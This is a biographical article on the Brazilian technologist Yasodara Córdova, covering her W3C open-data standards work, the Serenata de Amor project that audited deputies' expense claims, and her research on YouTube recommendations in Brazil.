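# Yasodara Córdova: a Brazilian technologist's career from W3C Brasil to Harvard and digital identity

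## Who is Yasodara Córdova, and what did she do at W3C Brasil?

Yasodara Córdova, known as Yaso, is a Brazilian designer, self-taught developer and researcher who works on open data, digital identity and privacy. Open data is data that anyone may use, change and share, in formats a computer can read. She spent four years at W3C Brasil, the Brazilian office of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards. There she co-chaired the group that developed an international standard on publishing data. She is now a deputy director of Dataprev, the state company that runs Brazil's social security data systems.

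Most of the dates in Córdova's career come from her own account. *Serenata de Amor*, a résumé on her website from about 2017, lists multimedia and data visualisation work at the state broadcaster Radiobrás, later EBC, from June 2006 to January 2010; a United Nations consultancy inside the Brazilian government from May 2010 to April 2012; and the W3C office from 2012 to 2016. It also lists her as director, from 2017, of Operação Serenata de Amor, a project that used software to look for suspicious spending by members of Congress. Identity Week's *Yasodara Cordova* (2026), a conference biography, adds later posts without dates: research at Harvard, work at the World Bank, a research post at the identity company unico IDtech and her present job at Dataprev. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this one is weak independent confirmation, and the older posts are easier to check.

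### News, consultations and a hackerspace

Córdova trained in design. When W3C introduced her to its other national offices in late 2012, it listed a design degree from the University of Brasília and a postgraduate course in marketing management. On her current website, she specifies industrial design.

At Agência Brasil, the state broadcaster's news agency, Córdova worked on video with links between clips, which the team called hypervideo. *Nação Palmares*, the web documentary that used it, won a Vladimir Herzog award, a Brazilian prize for human rights journalism. The news site Congresso em Foco reported in October 2008 that the prize in the internet category would go to the journalist André Deak and his team at the agency. Córdova says that a second Herzog award went to a series of articles on illiteracy, for which she designed the interfaces and charts, and that three more projects were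 finalists for another journalism prize. She writes that she won the Herzog twice, though calling her a member of the winning team would be closer to the 2008 report.

In 2010 she moved from news to the Ministry of Justice, where, as a UN consultant, she set up the platform for *Pensando o Direito* ("Thinking about the Law"), on which citizens debated laws and commented on draft bills. According to Sylff (2016), a fellowship programme, Córdova says the consultations she delivered included those on copyright reform and on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet rights law, which President Dilma Rousseff signed in April 2014. It is unclear from "delivered" how much of the software she wrote. In 2012 W3C credited her with consultation work at the Ministry of Justice, digital libraries at the Ministry of Culture and social media at the Presidency. This broadly matches her account but does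 not mention the Marco Civil.

Researchers disagree about how much such consultations achieve. Lifschitz and co-authors compared 2,095 comments from the Marco Civil forum with 4,177 tweets, 575 news articles and 175 parliamentary speeches, and found that arguments from the forum had reached the press and Congress. Daniel O'Maley spent more than 20 months among Brazilian internet activists and policymakers. In his doctoral thesis, *Networking Democracy* (2015), he argued that powerful corporate interests still dominated internet policy in Brazil, which could be true even if arguments from the forum reached Congress.

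Her last government work in this period was the Participatório, an online forum on youth policy for the Presidency's National Youth Secretariat. She designed the first version and says the platform later won a national prize, A Rede. According to the secretariat's own description, *SNJ's Participatório*, the forum was modelled on social networks, so that discussions on blogs and other sites would feed into it and vice versa. *As revoltas e seu impacto sobre a comunicação pública* (Rothberg, Luvizotto and Vanzini, 2014) describes the August 2013 launch as part of the government's response to that year's street protests. But Serpro, the federal data-processing company, dated the start of the project to 2012 in *Governo federal lança o Observatório Participativo da Juventude*, and Córdova's consultancy had ended in April of that year. If her dates are right, she designed the platform more than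 a year before the protests, so they help explain when it was launched more than why it was created.

Outside her jobs, Córdova co-founded Calango Hacker Clube in Brasília, as the Toda Peace Institute's biography, *Yasodara Córdova*, also states. A hackerspace is a workshop run by its members, who meet there to tinker with technology. Martins and Albagli (2020), in *Hackerspace movement*, date the Brazilian movement from the founding of the Garoa club in 2010. A researcher interviewed by the science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP highlighted Calango's Monitora Cerrado, a project to measure relative humidity, which is a serious concern in the region around the capital. The club still exists; the free-software community KDE listed it among the venues for KDE's thirtieth birthday in 2026.

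### W3C Brasil

Córdova joined the W3C Brasil office in May 2012. It had opened five years earlier as the consortium's first in South America, according to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Launches Office In Brazil* (2007). NIC.br, the non-profit that registers Brazil's internet domain names, hosts the office. Her manager was Vagner Diniz. In Open Knowledge Brasil's interview *É difícil afirmar que dados abertos são dados que atendem problemas reais*, Diniz said that without web standards, each computer would read the same information differently. His example was eSocial, the government site where employers register domestic workers. It did not run in the Safari browser, a fault that is easy to fix if developers follow the standards.

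Her early work at the office included hackathons, short events where programmers built applications from open data. She later led development of a platform for Open Data for Development, a network of organisations. The platform used RDF, a W3C data model that breaks information into small statements and gives the things in them web addresses, so that facts in one dataset can link to facts in another. Data in this form is called "linked data". The advantages of linked data are hard to see from outside, so Córdova put a switch on the platform's home page that turned it on and off.

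In November 2013, W3C Brasil and the Ministry of Planning held a national open data conference that included a course on the subject for fifty students. W3C reported that many of the students thought standards like RDF were very important but unfeasible, because the standards were complex and their institutions had little time to spare.

In a third project, Córdova's team returned to the consultations, working with the Ministry of Justice and a research group in Minas Gerais on a dashboard to help officials rewrite a bill after thousands of people had commented on it. The data protection bill was the test case. By her account, the team had finished analyzing that consultation but was still working on the dashboard.

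### What the working group had to solve

In October 2013, W3C sent its members a draft charter for a Data on the Web Best Practices Working Group and opened it to public comment until 24 November (W3C, 2013). The group started work that December, on the 11th according to Berkeley Lab's *W3C Approves New Data Activity* (2013), and its members then met weekly by telephone. The division of labour matters for judging Córdova's part. As the editors explain in Ceweb.br's *How to join a W3C Working Group*, chairs run the meetings and send out the agenda a day ahead, while editors write the text and have to consider comments from anyone, member or not.

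The text then passes through fixed stages, which W3C lists in its *Data on the Web Best Practices publication history*. The group published five working drafts between February 2015 and May 2016. In August 2016 the document became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which a group must gather evidence that its advice works in practice, and W3C asked publishers to test whether their datasets passed or failed each item. It became a Proposed Recommendation in December and a W3C Recommendation on 31 January 2017. A Recommendation is a finished standard endorsed by the consortium's director, but following it is voluntary.

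The underlying problem was that people who publish data and people who use it mostly do not know each other. According to the charter, reprinted in Archer (2014), *Initial draft of the evolving best practices document*, developers wanted data that was entirely accurate, regularly updated and always available, and publishers were likely to see things differently. Some developers wanted simple tables in CSV, a plain-text format, while others wanted linked data, and "the two sides are often disparaging of each other". Adler, an IBM executive and one of the chairs, also worried that without a description of where data came from, users assumed it was authoritative when it often was not.

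Phil Archer, the W3C staff member assigned to the group, thought the charter asked for far too much ("boil the ocean" was his phrase). By November 2014 the group had a skeleton of its main document but no published draft. A two-day meeting at the end of October got the work moving. Members agreed that every requirement had to be specific to publishing data on the web, encourage publication or reuse, and let someone check whether a publisher had met it. Several requirements failed these tests, including that publishers should choose datasets of high value or datasets that users wanted. The group considered these matters of policy.

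This made the job manageable, but it also excluded the problem that bothered Diniz. He told Open Knowledge Brasil in an interview that the officials who held the data chose what to release without considering demand, that hardly anyone used it, and that it was therefore hard to claim open data met real people's needs. The finished standard does little to address this. It recommends that publishers collect and share user feedback, which is useful once a dataset is out, but publishers still decide which datasets to release.

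### One spreadsheet

The Recommendation has 35 practices, each with a reason, an intended outcome, possible ways to achieve it and a test. Only the outcome is binding, so a publisher who achieves it with a different technology has still followed the practice. W3C illustrates the practices with a fictional city's bus timetables.

Suppose a city records its payments in a spreadsheet with columns for supplier, date and amount, and once a year posts it as a PDF on the finance department's page. Residents can read the PDFs, but anyone who wants to know how much one supplier received over five years would have to spend an evening retyping the figures.

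The city might begin with metadata, or information about the data. It adds a title, the responsible department, a contact, the period covered and the date of the last change. It also explains the columns, including whether "amount" means money the city promised or money it paid, because without that explanation two careful people can reach different totals from the same file. The city provides all this both as a web page for people and in a structured form that software can read, so that data catalogues can find the file automatically.

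A licence comes next, either as a link or as a copy of the terms. A newspaper can then tell whether it may republish the table, and a program that collects public datasets can skip those with unsuitable terms.

Next, the city replaces the PDF with a CSV file with one payment per row, which any spreadsheet or programming language can open. This practice requires that a program can extract the values, not only that a person can read them on a screen. A companion practice covers local conventions for dates and numbers. The date 4/7 means 4 July in Brazil and 7 April in the United States, and "2.000" means two thousand in Brazil and two in the United States. The city should write both in a neutral form, or at least state which convention it uses.

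When a city redesigns its website, links to its data files can break, and programs that rely on those links stop working. The standard therefore calls for a persistent address, designed to last, and a city that cannot promise one may use a redirection service. The same principle applies inside the table. If each supplier is listed by its company registration number instead of a name that clerks may spell differently, anyone can match the payments to the company register. The standard compares this to the network effect of the telephone, which became useful only once there was a second one.

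The last issue is versioning. In March the city finds a wrong payment and quietly replaces the file. Two reporters who downloaded it a week apart now have different figures and can't tell why. If each version has a number and its own address, and a short log lists the changes, both reporters can say exactly which file they used. Another address always leads to the latest version.

The city still has to decide whether to publish every row, since some payments go to individuals. W3C warns that combining datasets can identify people who couldn't be identified from any one of them, but it leaves this decision to the publisher too.

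Two smaller vocabularies, which are agreed sets of terms for describing something in a form software can process, accompanied the standard. The Data Quality Vocabulary lets publishers and users attach statements about quality to a dataset, such as how complete it is. The Dataset Usage Vocabulary provides terms for recording how people have used a dataset, such as in an application or a citation. Both came out in December 2016 as Notes, which do not have the standing of a Recommendation.

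The group's own *DWBP Implementation Report* collected cases to show that the practices were workable and already in use. W3C's *Data on the Web?* (2017) includes Brazil's federal procurement data among its examples of persistent addresses. These cases show that publishers can follow the advice, but not how many do or whether anyone uses the data more as a result.

### Who chaired the group

The December 2013 charter listed three initial chairs: Hadley Beeman, an invited expert from Britain, Steven Adler of IBM, and Córdova. Adler gave the same three names in February 2014. By November Deirdre Lee had become the fourth chair, and Archer described how they split the work. Lee and Beeman took primary responsibility for driving it forward, Adler handled engagement, and Córdova had "technical leadership". W3C's *Minutes of 12 December 2014* (2014) show Beeman chairing and Córdova taking notes.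 The group's archived home page lists the same four chairs.

Only W3C's *Data on the Web Best Practices Working Group (DW WG)*, a notice of 23 January 2014, lists Caroline Burle, Córdova's colleague at the Brazilian office, as her co-chair. *Ceweb.br contribui com definição de padrões para abertura de dados* (2016), published by their employer, NIC.br, lists Córdova as co-chair and Burle as an editor, alongside Newton Calegari, also of NIC.br, and Bernadette Lóscio of the Federal University of Pernambuco. The January notice was probably a mistake or reflected a plan that changed within weeks.

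Córdova seems to have stayed until the end of the group's work or close to it. When the Recommendation came out, W3C said that all three active chairs were women, and Beeman, Lee and Córdova were the only women among the four chairs. However, Córdova dates her time at the consortium only up to 2016. She writes in her résumé that the group produced its documents "under my guidance". That is a fair description for the chair with the technical role, but it doesn't mean that she ran the group alone or wrote the standard.

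Córdova co-chaired the group from its start in December 2013 until at least January 2016. According to her 2026 Identity Week biography, she was the first Brazilian to chair any W3C working group. That may well be true. Diniz told NIC.br's press office in 2016 that Brazilians made up almost half of the group, more than in any other at W3C, and W3C called it the first with such strong participation from Brazil, so an earlier Brazilian chair would be surprising. But W3C did not call her the first when it announced the group or published the standard, and confirming the claim would require checking the chairs of every earlier working group.

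## What was Operação Serenata de Amor, and what was her part in it?

Operação Serenata de Amor ("Operation Love Serenade") was a Brazilian civic tech project, one that builds software to help citizens take part in government or monitor it. Its program, Rosie, checked federal deputies' expense claims and flagged those that looked wrong. A small team of programmers and journalists started the project in 2016. Córdova joined later, and sources differ on her title.

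### The allowance

Since 2009 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has reimbursed its members for work expenses such as flights, fuel, car hire, office costs and meals. The deputy submits the receipt and signs a declaration taking responsibility for the expense. According to Dal Pozzo's master's dissertation *Operação Serenata de Amor* (2020), based on more than a hundred posts and reports by the project's members, the Chamber's finance office checks only that the paperwork is in order, and the deputy alone is responsible for whether the spending followed the rules.

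Some expenses had a monthly limit, such as R$6,000 (reais) for fuel, but meals had none. The only restrictions on meal claims were that deputies could not claim for alcohol or for anyone else's food.

The claims totaled about R$220 million in 2016. The Chamber published them as open data, but few people examined them. Deputies filed around 30,000 claims a month in 2015, and the file for earlier years was about 3.5 gigabytes, too big for ordinary spreadsheet software.

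A volunteer group, Operação Política Supervisionada, was already going through the receipts by hand. It found a deputy who had claimed for thirteen lunches in one day and another who had hired a car from a business that was actually a bakery. According to Dal Pozzo, the group got more than R$5 million returned in three years. Serenata's founders wondered how much more a program could find.

### Nine people and R$80,000

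The data scientist Irio Musskopf came up with the idea, according to *Transparência como instrumento de controle social* (Ferreira Neto, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that draws on interviews with creators and volunteers. Dal Pozzo names nine people who started the project. Musskopf led the technical work, Eduardo Cuducos was a software engineer, Felipe Cabral ran the administration and Pedro Vilanova handled journalism and communication. The others worked on data, software and marketing.

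The team raised R$80,424 online from 1,296 people in two months, above its target of R$61,280. Most of the money went on three months' pay for the team. The code was open, so outside programmers could contribute too, and about a hundred eventually did.

The name refers partly to Mona Sahlin, a Swedish minister who became notorious for buying a Toblerone and other items with a government card. It is also a joke about the grand titles that Brazil's Federal Police give their operations. The founders believed that large-scale corruption begins with small abuses, and therefore that small claims were worth questioning.

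### How Rosie worked

Rosie began by downloading the Chamber's data, which could be up to three months old. It then combined the claims with other sources, because there is little information in a receipt alone. Every Brazilian company has a registration number, the CNPJ, which appears on its receipts. The team could use that number to find out where the company was, what it sold, who owned it and whether it was still trading.

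The team struggled to get the company register. The tax authority let people look up only one company at a time, behind a test designed to block programs. When the team and another open data project, Brasil.IO, asked for the whole register, the tax authority referred them to the state-owned Serpro, which would have charged R$506,000, more than six times what the founders had raised. They appealed, and in 2018 the federal comptroller's office ordered the tax authority to release the register for free. This may have been the project's most useful result, since anyone could then use the register.

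The members' posts describe thirteen tests. A count from 2017, made before Rosie began publishing its suspicions, sorts the flags into five kinds. Two of these, invalid numbers and election spending, are not among the thirteen tests:

| Test | What made a claim suspicious | Method | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company status | The tax authority did not list the company as active | Fixed rule | 5,240 |
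| Meal price | The meal cost far more than usual for that restaurant | Machine learning | 2,158 |
| Travel | The deputy claimed for meals in different cities, too close together in time for the journey | Calculation from distance and time | 792 |
| Invalid number | The tax authority did not recognise the company or taxpayer number | Fixed rule | 16 |
| Election spending | The money went to a company set up for an election campaign | Fixed rule | 13 |

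These flags covered about R$3.2 million. The posts also mention tests for alcohol, inflated rents and companies owned by a deputy's relatives, but the count includes none of them. Dal Pozzo did not check which tests were in the code, so it is unclear whether Rosie ever ran these three.

Nearly two-thirds of Rosie's flags came from checking whether a company was active, which a clerk could also do with enough time. Serenata de Amor therefore overstates somewhat when its documentation describes Rosie as an artificial intelligence that applies machine learning to receipts.

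The meal test was harder to design because the rules set no maximum price. An expensive meal does not in itself break the rules, but it may mean that the deputy paid for someone else. Rosie used unsupervised machine learning to group restaurants by patterns in the data, without anyone first labelling them as cheap or expensive. It then looked for claims far outside the normal range.

The figures in this example, including the cut-off, are invented. Deputies usually claim about R$40 at a certain lunch place, and most claims fall within R$10 of that. If the program sets its limit at three times that spread above the average, or R$70, it would flag a claim for R$120 but not one for R$60. The same R$120 would pass at a steakhouse where deputies usually claim R$110, so the program has to compare each claim with others from similar restaurants.

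The deputy's lunch total would be the same whether he treated two assistants, in which case the flag is right, or ordered the one expensive fish on the menu, in which case it is wrong. Someone has to read the receipt or find the menu to tell which happened.

Once Rosie had a list of suspicious claims, a team member copied it by hand to the server that ran Jarbas, a public website. Jarbas showed the deputy's name, the amount, the reason for the flag and a picture of the receipt if the Chamber had supplied one. From May 2017 Rosie also posted the suspicions on Twitter, with a link to Jarbas. The posts sometimes stopped, usually because nobody had copied the latest list to the server. Keeping Rosie running all the time would have cost $160 a month, compared with $20 for Jarbas.

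### Complaints and refunds

At first the team checked every flag from Rosie before acting on it. LATINNO's *Operation "Love Serenade"*, an entry in a database of democratic innovations in Latin America, describes reviewers filing complaints through the procedure in Brazil's access to information law. By January 2017 more than 3,000 flags were awaiting review. Over five days that month, the team worked with Abraji, the Brazilian association of investigative journalists, to review 797 cases and sent the Chamber 587 complaints. The complaints covered R$340,207 in claims by 216 deputies. If each complaint matched one case, the reviewers rejected about a quarter of the cases they reviewed.

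Thirty days later the Chamber had answered 62 complaints. Deputies returned money in 36 of those cases, for a total of R$3,253, or about 1 per cent of the sum in question. In the other 26, the Chamber and the deputies found nothing wrong, and Musskopf asked in writing whether the mistake was the team's or the Chamber's.

The Chamber then sent a standard letter saying it would no longer pass such questions on to deputies. When project members visited deputies in March, the deputies told them the Chamber had already replied.

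Dal Pozzo considers the slow response a clear breach of the access to information law, which gives public bodies 20 days to reply, or 30 with a justification. He has a point about the delay, but the law entitles people to information, not to a ruling on whether a lunch was legitimate. The allowance's rules leave that question to the deputy. No one else was likely to take it up, because the federal audit court did not open cases over less than R$100,000 and the government's lawyers did not pursue debts below R$10,000. Those limits save public money, but almost every meal fell below them.

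### Naming deputies on Twitter

The team turned to public pressure instead, using a program that named deputies before anyone had checked its results. This reversed an earlier promise by Cuducos, who had written that the project presumed every deputy innocent and would name nobody until a suspicion had become a complaint and received an official answer.

Vilanova defended the change by arguing that the receipts were already public, and that if the suspicions were public too, everyone could examine them and correct mistakes. Serenata de Amor's README, the introductory file for its code, describes this as inviting citizens into a dialogue with politicians about public spending. In 2016, before Rosie named anyone, Cuducos had also argued that because the code was open, anyone could inspect it for bias and fix it.

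It is only a partial answer, because a receipt buried in a huge file does a deputy much less harm than a post calling it suspicious, and people who see the post may never see the correction. Still, the posts asked readers to help check the claim, and the more careful approach had recovered R$3,253.

The team found no way to track refunds in the Chamber's data until 2018. Musskopf then counted 134 deputies who had cancelled meal claims since 2009, worth R$50,569, 95 of them only after a complaint. Some of the money must predate the project, which began seven years after the start of the count. Ferreira Neto puts the total returned at about R$60,000. Even if Serenata was responsible for all of it, that is less than the public gave to build Rosie, and a small fraction of what the volunteers who read receipts by hand reportedly recovered.

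Musskopf replied that refunds were never the main aim. He wanted thousands of people to question small expenses, so that politicians would change their habits. As evidence, he compared the second half of 2016 with the second half of 2017. Deputies whom Rosie had named and who had returned money cut their meal spending by R$1,086 on average, against R$87 for the rest. The gap probably overstates Rosie's effect, because Rosie picked out people with unusually high claims, whose spending would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Having to return money may also have mattered more than the tweet.

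Another problem, according to Ferreira Neto, is that the allowance is a tiny part of public spending. Her interviewees also accepted that most Brazilians could not use the tools directly, and had journalists, researchers, activists and programmers in mind as users.

### After the first year

The project was short of money from March 2017 to January 2018, a period that one of Ferreira Neto's interviewees called "pindaíba", slang for being broke. In February 2018 Open Knowledge Brasil, a non-profit that promotes open data, took it over. Donations still fell short in January 2020, when 284 supporters were giving R$5,226 a month towards a target of R$15,000. By 2022 the organisation was mainly keeping the existing system running.

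The team had also worked on extending Rosie to the Senate, but the Senate did not publish scanned receipts. A later project, Querido Diário, collects the official gazettes in which Brazilian municipalities announce appointments and purchases. The gazettes are often PDFs that are hard to process with software. Open Knowledge Brasil launched the project in July 2021, and by March 2022 it fully covered 597 of the country's 5,570 municipalities. One journalist used it to investigate the collapse of health services in Manaus during the Covid-19 pandemic.

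Deputies' expenses remain contentious. In December 2025, *Câmara não protege condutas irregulares, diz Motta* (Oliveira, 2025) quoted a deputy defending his car hire against the suggestion that the rental company was a front.

### Director, CEO or adviser?

Córdova was not one of the nine people who started the project. Her résumé from about 2017 lists her as its director starting that year, when Rosie was already working. On her current website, she says she was its CEO but gives no dates. The two titles probably describe the same job.

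By 5 July 2017 she was an adviser, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório de Atividades 2017* (2017), the annual report of one of the Chamber's committees. If she stopped being director when she became an adviser, she was director for about six months at most. The project's accounts for November and December 2017 fit this, since they show payments for marketing, data science, journalism and community management but none for a director. However, the post may always have been unpaid.

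During those six months, the project ran short of money and moved to Twitter. A director would presumably have had a say in both, but Dal Pozzo attributes the Twitter decision to the team. Musskopf and his colleagues came up with the idea for Rosie and wrote the first version of the program.

The committee's report also lists Córdova as a member of Open Knowledge Brasil's advisory council, although she may have left it that March. She therefore had ties to the organisation before it took over Serenata, but it is unclear whether she helped bring about the takeover. Vilanova explained the move by citing the money, administrative help and legal support that Open Knowledge Brasil could offer.

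The report mentions her because she had given a talk to the Committee on Financial Oversight and Control about open data, artificial intelligence and "social control", the Brazilian term for citizens' scrutiny of government. The committee listed the talk separately from the 32 public hearings it held that year, so she was not giving evidence to an inquiry into deputies' expenses. The committee mainly oversees the federal administration, and a different office handles the allowance. Still, the committee had invited her, an adviser to the project, only months after the Chamber stopped dealing with the project's complaints.

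## What did she work on at Harvard and the World Bank?

Córdova went to Harvard in 2016 as a research fellow, later worked at the World Bank, and then took a master's degree at Harvard's school of government. Her best-known research from these years is a study of YouTube in Brazil that she did with communication researchers Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch. The New York Times drew on it for two investigations in 2019. YouTube accepted some of the findings and disputed others.

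### Fellowships at Harvard

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, announced her as a fellow for 2016–17. Fellows mostly work on site, each on their own subject. She studied how to preserve online spaces that nobody regulates, or "windowless rooms for freedom of expression". For 2017–18 the center listed her as an affiliate, a looser role that people can hold while working at other institutions. The World Bank says in its biography of her that she was connected with the center for almost three years, so the connection probably ended in 2019.

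In 2017 she also became a fellow of digital HKS, a project at Harvard's school of government, the Kennedy School. According to the Belfer Center's *digital HKS Offers Leaders Tools to Understand How Digital Applications Transform Government*, the project developed courses and brought together the teams that build governments' online services. Its fellows studied subjects such as the future of government work. That article does not name Córdova, but a World Bank event page lists her as a senior fellow at digital HKS for data and misinformation, and the Canadian magazine Policy Options also lists her as a fellow. The Toda Peace Institute lists her as a senior fellow of Berkman Klein as well, but that centre's own lists do not support this.

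Córdova was interested in platforms before her fellowships. In March 2016, while she was still at W3C, a computing magazine published a three-page article she had written with two other Brazilians: Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, and Danilo Doneda, a lawyer who helped draft Brazil's data protection law. In *Whither Social Media Governance?*, Almeida, Doneda and Cordova (2016) started from the fact that so many people use Facebook, YouTube and Twitter that they treat them as public spaces. The companies have their own rules, but the three argued that platforms also need governance to make sure they respect human rights. It is hard to decide who should do the governing, because a state with the power to make platforms protect users' speech could also use it to have that speech removed.

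Her fellowship topic began from the opposite worry, that too little of the internet would stay free of regulation. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply to the largest platforms but not to private spaces. That distinction is hard to apply to services like WhatsApp, which is both enormous and private. WhatsApp came up again in her work on YouTube.

In December 2016 she spoke at a workshop on how people were using technology to change lawmaking and legal services. In the programme, the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms, Law and Society* (2016), the organisers weighed hopes for more open and efficient government against concerns about privacy and security, and asked what people would think of governments using algorithms to decide about social security, education and health. Almeida moderated her panel, on the role of algorithms in digital democracy. The programme still described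 Córdova as co-chair of the W3C group, further evidence that she stayed until its work was nearly over.

Several short pieces on her Berkman Klein Center page are about who gains from data. *Big Data, Meager Returns?* (November 2018) followed a workshop of the same name on data and the Global South, whose organisers wanted to treat data as a public asset. The piece holds that there is no easy fix for the imbalance between developed and developing countries. *Can Data Become Part of a Development Strategy?* (April 2019) proposes that data should make new kinds of cooperative growth possible.

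She was more specific about democracy in her profile for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes platforms that their workers or users own. She argued that central control of public resources such as water produces small ruling elites, and that digital government should spread control more widely. She thought blockchain could help. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single official can quietly alter it. That would help against a corrupt clerk, but someone must still decide who gets the water, and whoever runs the pumps can ignore the record.

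### Mapping YouTube

Kaiser joined Berkman Klein in the same year as Córdova, to study right-wing populist movements online. He and Rauchfleisch, who is at National Taiwan University, had already mapped German and American YouTube by following the site's recommendations. Córdova joined them to do the same for Brazil. How the three divided the work is unclear, though the method evidently came from Kaiser and Rauchfleisch.

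YouTube's recommendation algorithm chooses what to offer a viewer next. The researchers use a program that opens a video or channel, records what YouTube recommends beside it, then opens each of those and records its recommendations too. After a few rounds, they have a map in which every link is a recommendation. Other software then looks for communities, which are groups of videos or channels with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

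Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019), in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, described how they and Córdova built the first map. They started with 451 channels: political channels, conspiracy theory channels and the top 250 on the statistics site SocialBlade. Adding the channels that their owners promoted brought the list to 1,851. The team then followed YouTube's "related channels" for five steps and ended up with 12,341.

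They wanted to know how Brazilian YouTube was organised. They looked closely at perhaps 3,000 of the 12,341 channels and came across about fifty sexually suggestive ones among them. They followed the video recommendations from there to a group of channels that consisted mostly of videos of small children.

Some of the videos seemed to come from the children themselves or their parents. The Social Science Research Council's *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles* reproduces an extract from the Times story in which a mother near Rio de Janeiro described how a video her daughter had made with a friend reached 400,000 views. YouTube had been recommending it to people who watched other videos of partly clothed children. No one at the company had to intend this, because the software gathered an audience that the families knew nothing about by matching videos with the people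 likely to watch them.

The group was far from mainstream YouTube. More than half of the channels on the map eventually led to it, but most of those were more than ten clicks away, so an ordinary viewer was unlikely to stumble on it. The greater danger was that YouTube would show more of these videos to people who were already looking for them.

The team reported the channels to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that handles such reports, and took legal advice. They then gave their data to the Times instead of writing an academic paper, because peer review would have taken at least a year and abusers could have learned where to look from a full account of the method. While the Times was asking for comment, YouTube removed the "related channels" feature, saying that few people used it. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch explained the method only after the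 removal, which also made the study impossible to repeat.

The Times published the story on 3 June 2019. YouTube replied in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, were innocent and broke no rules. It had barred younger children from live streaming without an adult, turned off comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors, and started recommending fewer videos of minors in risky situations.

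The Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019) says the discovery led YouTube to change its policy. The discovery was probably part of the reason, but YouTube described its measures as the work of the past several months, so some of them must have come before the story. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch welcomed the changes but doubted that YouTube would have acted without the newspaper. By late June, the company had still not contacted them.

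### Honey, garlic and Zika

On 11 August 2019 the Times published a second investigation, by Max Fisher and Amanda Taub, covering politics and health. The NZ Herald reprinted it. The health findings are easier to assess because the team later published a peer-reviewed paper on the subject.

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause microcephaly, an abnormally small head, in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. For *Fighting Zika With Honey* (2021), Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova collected the top 450 YouTube results for "Zika" from a server in Brazil, with the language set to Portuguese and no user logged in. They added the top ten recommendations for each video, then did the same for the newly added videos. This produced 20,509 videos, compared with almost 50,000 if none had overlapped.

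The software linked Zika to a musician called MC Zika. It also linked English videos on the virus to an old Yugoslav television series, *Žikina dinastija*, and from there to Serbian television. Nearly half of the recommendations joined two videos that shared at least one tag, a keyword that the uploader chooses. Shared tags might explain such mistakes, but the paper does not test whether they caused them.

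The false videos sat in the same communities as the accurate ones. The team had expected that they might form a community of their own, which YouTube could have found and removed fairly easily. The most recommended videos came largely from reliable sources, such as Drauzio Varella, a Brazilian doctor with nearly two million subscribers, and only one of the top twenty contained falsehoods. The false videos were mostly among the many that YouTube recommended less often. One of these offered honey and garlic as cures for Zika and had 120,491 views. YouTube later removed it.

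The paper concludes that misinformation was "always only one click away". This is too strong, since the honey video and two videos against vaccination entered the map only in the second round, at least two clicks from the search results. The paper also did not classify all the videos as true or false, so it cannot show what share of recommendations was misleading. Its evidence supports the narrower but useful point that removing misinformation from search results is not enough if the recommendations beside them lead to it.

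The Times had made a stronger claim, that YouTube frequently sent people who searched for Zika, or watched a reputable health video, towards conspiracy channels. A YouTube spokesman confirmed the findings on Zika, said the results were unintended and promised to change how search handled the subject. The newspaper may have overstated what the team found, or YouTube may have improved its results before the team collected the data for the paper.

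Doctors in Maceió, a north-eastern city that Zika had hit hard, told the Times that patients were refusing vaccines and mosquito larvicides because of videos they had seen. These accounts make the harm plausible, but the recommendation study did not measure what anyone did after watching.

Kaiser and colleagues suggested that on sensitive subjects like health, YouTube should recommend only certain verified accounts. They acknowledged a difficulty with this, because one of the anti-vaccination videos came from a verified account.

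### Did YouTube radicalise Brazil?

For the political part, the team's server opened a popular channel or entered a search term, followed the top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times. The Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube Radicalized Brazil* (2019) reports that videos about politics or even entertainment often led to right-wing channels full of conspiracy theories. Someone who watched one far-right channel would often see many more. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had brought marginal channels together and then built an audience for them.

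A map of recommendations is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion, but not for the second half, which is about viewers. If three of the ten videos beside a guitar lesson are far-right rants, the map records three links whether a million people click on them or nobody does. The server was also not a normal viewer. A logged-in teenager who only watches guitar lessons may see none of the rants, while one who has watched a rant before may see six.

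The Times did find one such teenager, Matheus Dominguez, who was learning the guitar from YouTube videos when the site recommended Nando Moura, an amateur guitar teacher who also posted far-right tirades. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman with a large YouTube following, had won the presidency in 2018, and a local vice-president of his party said that YouTube's recommendations had been his own political education. Such stories show that recommendations can draw people into far-right politics, but not how often this happens.

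The newspaper's other evidence came from Almeida's team in Minas Gerais, which worked separately from Córdova's. The team analysed transcripts and comments from thousands of videos and found that right-wing channels had gained viewers far faster than others. After YouTube changed its algorithm, positive mentions of Bolsonaro rose sharply while polls still showed him to be deeply unpopular. The Times took this as a sign that YouTube was doing more than reflecting opinion. That may be right, but an enthusiastic minority can fill a comment section long before it shows up in the polls. Brazil was also going through a recession and a series of corruption scandals, as the Times acknowledged, and these would have helped an outsider anyway.

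YouTube said that its systems favoured no political viewpoint and that its internal data contradicted the researchers' findings. But it refused to give the Times that data, or the statistics that could have settled the dispute. Its refusal makes the denial hard to believe, though the researchers could still be wrong.

A week later, Internet Governance Project's *More Debate about Social Media's Impact on Society* (2019) objected that the case against YouTube relied on blog posts, interviews and newspaper articles instead of peer-reviewed work, and that maps of recommendations show only how groups of videos cluster. The Zika paper later answered part of the first objection but did not test the claim about politics. Kaiser's own claims were more cautious than the headlines. "The algorithm doesn't force you to click on anything," he said in Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending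 kids’ videos to pedophiles* (2019), although he thought it made going further easier.

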